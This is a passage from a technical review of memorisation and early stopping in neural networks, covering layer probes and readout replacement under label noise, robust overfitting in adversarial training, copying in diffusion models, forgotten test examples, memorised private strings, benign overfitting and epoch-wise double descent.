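- On MNIST it stayed above 90% at corruption degrees up to 80%. At p = 80% the probe on the final network was therefore at least six points worse.
- On Fashion-MNIST, at least one layer's probe came near the early-stopped accuracy at every corruption degree below 100%.
- On CIFAR-100, the probe on at least one of AlexNet's layers beat the early-stopped network when p was below 60%.

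The early-stopped accuracy may be the peak on the test set, in which case it is slightly inflated. Even so, someone who has saved checkpoints would usually gain little by probing the final network instead of going back to an early checkpoint. AlexNet is the one case where probing could be worthwhile.

### How latent generalisation changes during training

Latent generalisation is the accuracy on true test labels that a probe can extract from a layer, whatever the network predicts. Measuring it only at the final epoch can't show whether it persisted from early in training or developed later. In their second study, Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore fitted new probes at epoch 0, every second epoch up to 20, and every fifth or tenth epoch after that.

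In most networks, MASC's accuracy rose with the network's test accuracy until the peak. The network's accuracy then fell sharply, while MASC's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less steeply and levelled off higher. On some layers, MASC was less accurate than the network. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, changed these curves little.

The two curves rise together early in training, which suggests that the same process improves both the features and the network's own predictions. It is unknown why the curves separate afterwards.

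ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 behaved differently. Its first measured layers each produce 16,384 numbers per image. At the higher corruption degrees, MASC on these layers beat the best early-stopped accuracy even when the network was untrained. During training, MASC's accuracy stayed almost flat on the earliest layer and rose slightly before flattening on the next. Of the layers in this network, MASC did best on these. The gains in the table's ResNet-18 row, such as 20.0% to 43.9% at p = 80%, therefore owe little to anything the network learned in training and kept while memorising.

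### Probes that memorise too

The result can depend on which probe is used. The standard choice is logistic regression, a linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy, as a network's readout does. Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted one to each layer for 20 epochs, using the corrupted labels. In most networks other than ResNet-18, the probe's accuracy on at least one or two layers largely followed the network's test accuracy, including the fall after the peak. On other layers, the probe's accuracy often levelled off below MASC's.

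This probe may do poorly even when the features still separate the classes, because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can itself fit wrong labels, especially when the network has already arranged its training images to match them. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest this explanation but haven't tested it. MASC doesn't search for weights that reproduce the training labels, so it has less opportunity to fit individual mislabelled images.

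A logistic-regression probe fitted to noisy labels may therefore score low either because the features have lost the information or because the probe has memorised the labels. Refitting the same probe to a small set of correctly labelled images can separate these explanations, provided the network was not trained on those images. A strong penalty on large weights also makes it harder for the probe to fit individual images.

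### Replacing the readout

Ketha and Ramaswamy built the vector linear probe intermediate-layer classifier (VeLPIC), a linear counterpart to MASC, so that they could put it inside the network. VeLPIC uses one direction per class instead of a subspace.

1. Collect each class's output vectors and their negatives, as for MASC, and keep only the first principal direction.
2. Check its sign. Principal components analysis can return a direction or its exact opposite. If the class's training vectors have a negative average projection onto the direction, flip it.
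3. Scale the direction to length 1 and call it v_c. For a new output vector x, predict the class with the largest x·v_c.

MASC squares its projections, so it doesn't need the second step. VeLPIC's scores are linear in x, as a readout's are. If VeLPIC uses the last hidden layer, an experimenter can replace the rows of the readout's weight matrix with the class vectors and set its biases to zero, and the network will then make the same predictions as the probe. This takes one pass over the corrupted training set and one principal components analysis per class, with no further training.

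In most of the networks, the edit immediately and substantially raised test accuracy at every epoch measured late in training. In several of them, training accuracy then settled near the share of training labels that were correct, as it would if the network no longer reproduced the wrong ones. In these networks, changing only the final layer was enough to recover accuracy lost to memorisation.

The exception was ResNet-18, whose edited network was less accurate than the original, especially at lower corruption degrees. None of the probes had done better than the network on ResNet-18's later layers, so there was no extra accuracy at the last layer to transfer. MASC did well on the early layers, which the readout does not use directly.

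The gain from replacing the readout doesn't reliably last through further training. Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the readout at epoch 40 and then trained for 60 more epochs on the same corrupted labels, with one run per setting. Accuracy typically jumped at the replacement and in many cases declined again, although usually not as far as without the replacement. The convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST lost little accuracy at low and moderate corruption degrees. The one on CIFAR-10 soon returned to roughly the accuracy it had without the replacement, and the perceptron on CIFAR-10 at p = 80% ended up less accurate than without it. The replacement is therefore better made after training ends.

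A probe can also improve the training data instead of the weights. In their first study, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the training labels with MASC's predictions and trained the memorised network for up to 30 more epochs. This raised test accuracy on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST and, for the convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, but usually not above the probe's accuracy. Relabelling failed where the probe was inaccurate on training images. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at p = 20%, it corrected 6% of the wrong labels and made 24% of the correct ones wrong.

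### Evidence that the features get worse too

A successful readout replacement shows that much of the lost accuracy is recoverable at the last layer, but not that the features are as good as they were at the peak. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, measured both parts throughout training. They write the network as

f(x) = W φ(x),

where φ, the encoder, is everything up to the last hidden layer and W is the matrix of readout weights. At each checkpoint they measured several things:

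- the accuracy of a linear probe on φ(x) and the network's own accuracy, whose difference shows how far W falls short of a good readout;
- the critical dimension, roughly the smallest number of random directions onto which one can project the features and still have an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary (it is inversely related to manifold capacity, so lower is better);
- the alignment between features and labels, which is high when images with the same label have more similar features than images with different labels, and which indicates how quickly a fresh readout would start to learn.

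Their probe used a strong penalty on large weights.

Chou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels changed to a wrong class. With wrong labels, test accuracy peaked, fell and later partly recovered, a double descent over epochs instead of network width. During the fall, the probe predicted the true labels of both training and test images more accurately than the network did, so the final layer was performing below what the features allowed. At the same time, the probe's accuracy stopped improving, the critical dimension rose and the alignment with the labels fell, and they conclude that the features deteriorated as well. During the later recovery, the features of mislabelled training images matched their wrong labels better than the features of correctly labelled images matched theirs. None of this appeared in the run without wrong labels.

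Chou and colleagues count features as degraded when probe accuracy falls and the critical dimension rises. Probe accuracy levelled off in this experiment but did not fall, so the features did not deteriorate by that definition. The two measures can disagree because a probe is trained to find the best boundary, while the critical dimension reflects how well typical directions separate the classes.

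In the cat and dog example from the start of this section, the best readout still has 97.7% accuracy when the standard deviation of the second, uninformative number grows from 0.1 to 1. The accuracy of a readout that weights both numbers equally drops from 97.5% to 81%. The features still contain all the information about the class, but fewer readouts can use it well, and a readout fitted to few or noisy examples is more likely to perform badly.

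One experiment in the same paper does meet the full definition, without any wrong labels. The experimenters trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images after multiplying the initial weights by six. While test accuracy was stuck at a low level, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the features themselves were getting worse. Neither change occurred with ordinary initial weights and 10,000 images.

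On ResNet-18, the two groups' results seem to conflict. Ketha and Ramaswamy found no probe on the later layers that beat the network, whereas Chou and colleagues found one on the last hidden layer that did, with the same architecture and dataset. But their methods differed in several ways. Chou and colleagues used a heavily penalised probe, trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and changed at most 20% of the labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy mention no cropping or flipping in their training description, ended their runs once training accuracy was nearly perfect, and trained with up to 72% of labels wrong. Replacing the readout may therefore have failed in their ResNet-18 because of the training recipe or the probe as much as the architecture. Fitting a heavily penalised probe to the last layer of their networks would test this directly.

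## Memorisation and late decline when no labels are wrong

When no labels are wrong, test accuracy on ordinary image tasks barely falls after its peak, as in Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs. But test accuracy is an average over unaltered inputs, so it can miss other kinds of deterioration. Late in training, a network can become easier to fool with altered inputs, start copying its training data, or misclassify images it used to get right. It can also memorise a private detail long before validation loss starts to rise. Detecting each of these problems requires a separate measurement at several checkpoints.

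### Robustness to deliberate changes in the input

An attacker who knows a network's weights can usually find a tiny change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Adversarial training defends against this by training on images that the experimenter has changed in the same way. In the most common setting, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Training looks for the weights that minimise

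sum over training images of [max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)],

where x is an image, y its correct label and δ any allowed change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum. It starts from a random change, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than 8, and repeats, typically ten times.

Robust error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies under such an attack, and clean error is the share it misclassifies when the images are unchanged. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked both during training in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is from the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and the second is an average over the last five epochs.

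| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Robust error (%) | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |

On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose by 7 to 8 points. Choosing a checkpoint by clean accuracy would have selected a late and much less robust network. The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published network. Its robust error had a standard deviation of nearly nine points over the last five epochs, so the size of its decline in robustness is uncertain.

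These results changed how researchers compare training methods. TRADES, a newer method that balances clean against robust accuracy, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Its public code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut, so the method in effect included early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end on a Wide ResNet, an image network with many channels per layer, robust error rose from 44.1% at the peak test epoch to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack, slightly lower than the published TRADES error.

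Each of these early checkpoints was chosen for having the best test result, so their errors are somewhat optimistic. But choosing the checkpoint with a validation set gave nearly the same error. With 1,000 training images held out and a smaller network, ResNet-18, the checkpoint with the best validation score had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the best test result.

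On CIFAR-10, the best epoch came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother error curves, but robust error still rose late in training, and its lowest value was higher than with the abrupt cuts. On SVHN, the rise began before any cut. Penalising large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images didn't solve the problem. ResNet-18 networks trained to the end with these measures had robust errors between 48.8% and 55.2%, all higher than with early stopping alone.

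Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure that affects a form of adversarial training that takes less compute because it uses a single-step attack. In a run described by *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under a ten-step attack on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, so the training log looked normal. Testing a few training images with a stronger attack is enough to detect this failure. The slower decline in the table shows up only on held-out images, because robust error on the training set keeps falling.

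### More data moves the best epoch to the end

A larger training set can remove the late decline in robustness. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added artificial images to CIFAR-10 and trained Wide ResNets with TRADES for 400 epochs. The images came from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the best and last epochs.

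| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4 → 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7 → 48.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9 → 53.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9 → 59.1 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8 → 62.8 |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.3 → 64.2 |

About 500,000 generated images, ten times the size of the original training set, were enough to close the gap. With 20 million images and larger batches, longer training kept raising robust accuracy at the last epoch, from 63.8% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. The best epoch in the longest run was 2,358.

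Every epoch in these runs has 50,000 images, rather than being a full pass over the data. In the runs with larger batches, 10,000 of these were real and 40,000 were generated. A run of 400 epochs therefore draws 16 million generated images from a pool of 20 million, so the network sees each one less than once on average. Even in 2,400 epochs, it sees each generated image only about five times and has little opportunity to memorise it.

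*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) looked for the training images that cause the decline. For each of several architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks, ten random seeds for each of six training methods, and recorded which training images each network misclassified at its most robust epoch. All 60 networks misclassified the same 8,979 images with MobileNet-V2, a small architecture, 5,217 with ResNet-18 and 1,559 with the largest Wide ResNet. These images may be correctly labelled, but the architecture can't learn a robust pattern that fits them. They continue to drive the weight updates after the network has fitted the other images, much as wrong labels do, and the network ends up fitting their individual noise.

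Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network that learns from the predictions of a second network, called the teacher. If the teacher is confident about the unlearnable images, the student network memorises noise, which eventually overwhelms the robust pattern it had learned. If the teacher is uncertain about them, this memorisation is suppressed. In line with this, students in their experiments overfitted less when the teacher was a best-epoch checkpoint of the same architecture, and more when it was a final-epoch checkpoint. The number of unlearnable images can't be the only factor, though, because larger networks have far fewer of them, and Rice and colleagues still found a large gap between best and final robust error at every network width they tried.

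Changing the optimizer doesn't remove the decline either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer optimizer, improved robustness in the early and middle epochs, but in several runs the last checkpoint was still much less robust than the best one.

### When diffusion models start to copy

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns by restoring training images that the experimenter has added noise to. Training needs no labels, but a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate only copies of its training images.

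Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, measured when copying begins. They trained models with about half a billion weights on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and generated 32,768 images from each at regular checkpoints. For each generated image x they found the closest training image x′ and the second closest x″, and counted x as a copy if

distance(x, x′) / distance(x, x″) < 1/3.

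An image counts as a copy if it is much closer to its nearest training image than to the next nearest. An image at distances 2 and 9 is a copy, since the ratio is 0.22, but one at distances 6 and 9 is not, since the ratio is 0.67. Comparing the two distances helps because a bland image can be fairly close to many training images at once, whereas a copy is close to only one.

Training and validation loss fell together until a certain step, when validation loss began to rise and so did the share of generated images that were copies. By the end of training, that share ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. In a model trained on 16,384 images, image quality and variety were also best around the step where the losses split, when none of the generated images were copies.

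In a second experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity portraits and had both generate images from the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Once the models began copying their training images, their outputs diverged, each towards its own training set.

The number of training steps before copying began grew about in proportion to the size of the training set, for both images and text. Doubling the training set also doubles the number of steps per epoch, so with a fixed batch size copying should begin at about the same epoch whatever the size of the dataset. With larger batches, copying should begin at a later epoch, because it began after nearly the same number of steps with small batches as with the whole training set in every batch, and the same number of steps makes up more epochs when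 batches are larger.

Their explanation uses a simplified model with fixed features, which, like linear regression, learns a pattern with eigenvalue λ in a time of about 1/λ. Patterns shared by many images keep about the same λ however large the training set is. The pull towards one particular training image has a λ proportional to 1/P, because that image is only one of P. At noise level σ, the time needed to learn that pull is at least of order

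P / σ^ν,

where ν depends on how smooth the model is, and is 1 or 2 for two standard cases. Bonnaire and colleagues independently found separate time scales for generalising and for copying in a network whose first layer stays fixed. As *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) explains, both can be calculated from the curvature of the loss at the start of training.

*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) also supports the proportional rule. It fitted the onset of copying to a power of the training-set size and found exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1, so doubling the data makes copying start about 2.0 to 2.1 times later. This held for diffusion models and for GPT-type language models, which predict the next token. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that larger models start to copy sooner, and argues that models trained on very large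 datasets rarely copy because the onset lies beyond any affordable training run.

Stopping training at the onset of memorisation offers limited protection, for two reasons. First, the onset can be detected late. In experiments with artificial data, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models reproduced fragments of training examples before they reproduced any whole example, so a test for whole copies detects memorisation late. Second, stopping before the onset doesn't guarantee a good model. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings that followed a known set of grammar rules. The theoretical estimate of the number of examples needed to learn the rules was about 4,096. A model trained on 256 examples generated valid strings only once it was copying its training examples, while one trained on 16,384 learned the rules well before copying began.

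Training and validation loss also diverge when ordinary language models train on the same text many times. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained for 100 epochs on a small body of text had its lowest validation loss at epoch 16. The loss then rose steadily to well above its level after one epoch.

### Test images that the network used to classify correctly

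Even when test accuracy rises throughout training, the network can lose the ability to classify some test images while it learns others. Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, measure this with the forget fraction, the share of test images that the network classified correctly at epoch e but misclassifies at the final epoch E. If T is the test set and M_E is the set of test images that the final network gets wrong, then

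F_e = acc(e, M_E) × |M_E| / |T|,

where acc(e, M_E) is the accuracy at epoch e on those images. The opposite quantity, L_e, is the share of test images that were wrong at epoch e and are right at the end. The two account for the whole change in accuracy:

acc(E, T) = acc(e, T) + L_e − F_e.

Suppose a network classifies 780 of 1,000 test images correctly at epoch 60 and 800 at the end. Of the 200 images that the final network gets wrong, it classified 70 correctly at epoch 60. The forget fraction is then (70/200) × (200/1,000) = 7%. Since accuracy rose by 2 points, L_e, the fraction of test images classified wrongly at epoch 60 but correctly at the end, must be 9%. The accuracy curve shows only the 2-point gain, so measuring the forget fraction requires saving predictions for every test image at every checkpoint.

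Stern and colleagues found forgetting in every combination of network and dataset they tried, including recent architectures trained on ImageNet without added label noise. Within the same family, bigger networks had a larger forget fraction, even though their accuracies were about the same. The forget fraction was also larger when the training set was small.

Some forgetting is only random fluctuation. Images near the boundary between two classes can switch sides from one epoch to the next, and two equally accurate checkpoints will disagree on a few. Fluctuation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because for much of the run the network correctly classified many of the images it got wrong at the end. A simple control is to compute the forget fraction between neighbouring late epochs and see how much larger it is for earlier epochs.

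The checkpoint from epoch 60 is worse overall than the final network, so the forget fraction is also not a reason to go back to it. Stern and colleagues instead average the final network's class probabilities with those of the earlier checkpoints that do best on the examples it misclassifies, using a validation set to choose the checkpoints and their weights. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, of this combination, the single best validation checkpoint and two simpler averages.

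| Network and dataset | Best single checkpoint | Average of last epochs | Average of evenly spaced epochs | Checkpoints chosen by forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.3 | 65.6 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 82.9 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 80.3 |

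Averaging several networks usually raises accuracy even when none of them has forgotten anything, so the fairest baseline is an average over the last epochs. For ResNet-50, this baseline accounts for nearly all of the gain. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and for ConvNeXt-L, most of the gain requires earlier checkpoints, as expected if the network lost something useful during training. Evenly spaced checkpoints did almost as well in these two cases, so including some from the middle of training matters more than choosing them by forgetting.

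The forget fraction describes what happens to performance on new examples, while an older measure with a similar name, the number of forgetting events, describes the training examples. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count a forgetting event each time a training example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified. They found that networks forget some examples often and others never, and used the counts to decide which examples they could drop from the training set.

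### Secrets memorised before the best epoch

A model can memorise training data while its validation loss is still falling. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. They trained a small language model on this text and stopped at the lowest validation loss. When given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model produced the rest of the number.

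To measure such memorisation, they plant a random string in the training text and rank it among all the strings that could have stood in its place, by the probability that the model gives each one. With R possible strings,

exposure = log₂ R − log₂ rank.

The exposure of a random nine-digit number can reach about 30, when the model ranks it first among the billion possibilities. An exposure of 3 puts it in the most likely eighth. In a model trained on a tenth of the news text, the planted number's exposure rose from 3 after one epoch to 8 after three, which put it in the most likely 1/256.

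When a model was trained on a twentieth of the text, its test loss was lowest at epoch 10. The planted number's exposure rose quickly until then, and the number ranked first in every later epoch. Stopping at epoch 10 would have given no protection. Penalties on large weights and dropout didn't reduce exposure. The risk depends strongly on how often a string appears and how much other text there is. In a commercial model trained on about a billion sequences, a planted phrase that occurred once showed no sign of memorisation, and one that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

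Newer evidence is slightly more favourable to early stopping. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, all containing private details. One of its measures uses two models, each trained on half of the data, and takes the difference between the log-probabilities they give the same token. If the model that saw a record gives a digit a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.05, the difference is ln 10, or about 2.3. Patterns that both halves share cancel out, leaving what is specific to the records that one model saw.

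Memorisation continued to rise after the best epoch and levelled off at about ten times that number of epochs, so stopping at the best epoch avoided much of it. In Carlini and colleagues' study, by contrast, exposure peaked at the best epoch, but the two studies used different models, data and measures. In both, the model had already memorised some private details by its best epoch.

Early stopping did least to prevent models from memorising rare details that nothing else in the text predicts. The best epoch is the one with the lowest average loss over all the validation text, and a few unpredictable tokens hardly affect that average. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this by adding a small share of examples whose answers were random four-digit numbers, which could only be memorised, to a training set of otherwise easy examples. Models memorised these answers more strongly when such examples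 were rare.

Methods that limit what a model can learn from any single example work better than stopping early. Carlini and colleagues used differentially private training, which caps each example's effect on the weights and adds noise. It cut exposure from 31 to about 3 and raised test loss from 1.17 to 1.26. In the fine-tuning experiments, differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Another method penalised the model on tokens that it predicted much better than a model trained on the other half of the data. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of performance.

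## Judging when training to the end is as good or better

Going back to an earlier checkpoint often doesn't improve test accuracy. It usually doesn't on ordinary image tasks with correct labels, and some networks memorise even wrong labels without becoming less accurate on new data. In other runs, test accuracy falls for a long time and then climbs to a new high. A falling validation curve looks much the same whether or not the run will recover, so deciding whether to keep training also requires considering the network's size, the share of wrong labels, the amount of data and how long the run can last.

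### Large, deep networks

The best evidence that training to the end can be safe with noisy labels is Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiment with images of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled automobiles. Their simplest network had fixed random features, so training adjusted only the readout. The others, which learned all their weights, were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, and two residual networks, which have shortcut connections, with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image, or roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 in total.

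Nothing in the training recipe discouraged memorisation. The networks minimised the squared loss at a constant learning rate for 1,500 epochs, without altered copies of the images or a penalty on large weights. Each curve averages about 30 runs with different initial weights.

Accuracy on new cats and dogs fell late in training for the fixed-feature and two-layer networks and for the smaller versions of the deeper ones. The larger, deeper networks lost almost no accuracy after fitting every automobile. Their squared loss was still falling slowly at epoch 1,500, so they had memorised every label without fitting the target values exactly.

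A more typical training recipe gave the same result. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained five deep architectures, each with about 2.7 million weights, on 6,144 images. They used cross-entropy, random crops and flips, and a learning rate that fell smoothly until epoch 400 and then stayed constant. All five networks memorised every automobile. Their test error levelled off close to its lowest value and stayed there until the runs ended, at epoch 1,000 for one of the residual networks and 2,000 for the other four.

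One of the residual networks was also trained with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images, batch sizes of 128 to 1,024 and 0% to 80% random labels. The height of the plateau varied widely, but test error did not rise much after memorisation in any of these runs.

In the runs with up to 80% random labels, the randomly labelled images were automobiles, which the network never had to classify at test time. When the experimenters randomly labelled 1,400 cats and dogs instead, half of the random labels were correct by chance, so only about 10% of the 7,000 training labels were wrong. The larger deep networks behaved much as before, but some of those trained with the squared loss still had a visible gap between their lowest and final error.

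From these results, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. Other experiments contradict this as a general rule. Lin and colleagues trained a 34-layer network with about 21 million weights, more than 400 per training image, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise still fell by eight points. It might have recovered if training had continued past 100 epochs, but Chou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 4,000 epochs with 10% and 20% wrong labels and saw only a partial recovery. Both tasks had ten classes instead of two. It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the number of classes and how much from the share of wrong labels.

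### Benign overfitting

In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when a linear regression model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which is known as benign overfitting. Roughly, there must be very many directions in which the inputs vary only a little, so that the model can spread the noise thinly across them.

The earlier regression example had 100 training examples, one direction with signal and 99 empty directions in which the inputs had a variance of 0.01 each. Fitting every label gave an excess test error of 1.0, as bad as no training at all. Now spread the same total variance over 10,000 empty directions, with 0.0001 in each. The empty parts of any two examples are then almost perpendicular. The model can fit the noise in one label using a combination of directions that barely affects any other example. With n examples, M empty directions and noise variance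 σ², the empty directions add an excess error of about

σ² × n / M = 1 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.01.

Noise in the signal direction adds another 0.01, for a total of 0.02. Stopping at the best moment would have given about 0.01. The overfitting is benign, since 0.02 is tiny compared with 1.0, but the earlier checkpoint is still better. The end of training is the best moment only under a stronger condition than benign overfitting.

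### A model in which the end is provably best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that stronger condition for kernel methods, which predict by adding up a new input's similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight. In their model, the inputs are random points in many dimensions, and a hidden flat boundary determines each point's true class. A share ε of the training labels is set by coin flips, and the rest are correct.

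The kernel computes the similarity S(r) of two inputs from their overlap r, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two different inputs.

- A is the slope of S at zero. For two different inputs, S(r) is very nearly S(0) + A × r, so A governs how strongly training examples influence predictions for new inputs.
- B is S(1) − S(0) − A, the amount by which an input's similarity to itself exceeds that straight-line formula. It connects each training example only to itself, so it can absorb a wrong label with almost no effect on other predictions.

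B is therefore close to a lookup table for the training set. The test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label exactly if

A / (A + B) ≤ (2/π) × (1 − ε)².

Otherwise, stopping early gives a lower test error. (This rearranges their formula, with A and B for their μ₁² and μ⋆².) The right-hand side is the share of the variation in the labels that a linear function of the input can explain. Training to the end is best when the common pattern's share of the kernel's strength is no larger than its share of the variation in the labels.

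The kernel S(r) = exp(−2(1 − r)) has A = 0.27 and B = 0.59, so its share is 31%. With 20% random labels the threshold is 41%, so training to the end is best. With 40% random labels the threshold falls to 23%, so early stopping helps. Replacing the 2 in the exponent with 1 gives a broader kernel with a share of 58%, and early stopping then helps once about 4% of the labels are random.

The threshold separates three kinds of kernel:

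- Above it, test error falls and later rises as the model fits the coin flips.
- Below it, test error falls all the way to the end, but other kernels reach a lower error.
- Exactly at it, the end of training has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any time.

This is because B acts like a permanent penalty on large weights. In a direction where the inputs vary by an amount s, the fully trained model learns only a fraction s / (s + B/A) of what an ordinary linear fit would. This is ridge regression with a penalty of B/A. If that penalty is at least as large as the ideal one, more training can't overfit the shared pattern. If it is too small, stopping early partly compensates.

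An explicit penalty has the same effect as a larger B. For kernels above the threshold, the best explicit penalty gives a lower test error than the best stopping time.

The number of training examples changes how much early stopping helps, but not whether it helps. The benefit can also be small. For one kernel, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark benefits of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points on their diagram, far below the falls of 30 points or more in small networks on MNIST.

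Simulations with the full kernel matched the theory. On 3,072 photographs of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, some kernels benefited from early stopping and others barely did. The kernels that barely benefited were not always the most accurate.

The theory doesn't explain the deep networks. A kernel's similarity measure is fixed in advance, while a network learns its own features, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how size, depth and training would produce a favourable balance between shared and individual fitting. Montanari and Urbani analysed two-layer networks that do learn features and found instead that test error rises late in training. A practitioner can't calculate A and B for a residual network and use them to decide whether to stop.

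### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again within one training run. Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues first reported it for deep networks in 2019, as *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) notes. They found that test error peaked at about the point where training error reached zero, then fell as training continued. They explained that a training procedure can fit more examples as training goes on, and that test error peaks when the number it can fit is about equal to the size of the training set.

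Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, proposed a different cause. In their account, label noise affects the features a network learns quickly but barely affects some useful features it learns slowly. Test error falls as the network learns the fast features, rises as it fits their noise, and falls again as it learns the slow ones.

The formulas for fast and slow directions in linear regression can illustrate this. Let one direction with L = 1 contribute a signal worth 1.0 of test error, and let its noise cost N once the model has fitted it fully. Let another direction with L = 0.01 contribute a signal worth 0.3 and no noise. The excess test error at time t is

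exp(−2t) + (1 − exp(−t))² × N + 0.3 × exp(−0.02t).

| Cost of the noise, N | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 50 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

With little noise, test error falls throughout training. With moderate noise, it rises after its first minimum but later falls below it, so training to the end is best. With heavy noise, test error also falls a second time but stays above the first minimum, so early stopping is better.

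Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet-18 networks of four widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels, using ten seeds per setting. Without random labels, test error fell steadily at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any noise level. In the standard network, double descent appeared from about 2.5% random labels, but test error was still lowest at the end of training with up to 5%. In a wider network, this held up to 7.5%. At 10%, both networks had lower test error at their first minimum than at the end of training.

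They also removed the double descent in two ways, which supports their explanation. When they kept only the 100 largest components of variation in the training images, the second descent disappeared, but accuracy fell because the discarded components were useful. When they replaced the last layer at each checkpoint with weights calculated as if it had trained forever, test error no longer rose and fell, and with noisy labels it was lower than in ordinary training. When labels are noisy, refitting the last layer may therefore be an alternative to waiting for the second descent that takes less computation.

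In most runs with more label noise, the first low in test error is hard to beat. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Test error fell until epoch 12, rose until epoch 41 and then fell again until the run ended at epoch 1,000. In their experience, the second descent doesn't go below the first low.

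The network also has to be large enough for its test error to fall a second time. At 20% noise, the test error of convolutional networks below a certain width did not fall again within 4,000 epochs, according to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* trained three perceptrons on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, and only the largest showed a second descent. Its test loss rose from epoch 100 to epoch 7,000, then fell until the run ended at epoch 100,000. The smallest network's test loss rose and did not recover within a million epochs, and the middle one's stagnated. All three fitted the wrong labels about equally well, so memorising all the training data isn't enough to make the test loss fall again.

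The researchers call the largest network's final state benign overfitting, citing the falling test loss as evidence. Test loss can fall because the network makes fewer errors or because its errors become less extreme.

### How patience ends a run too soon

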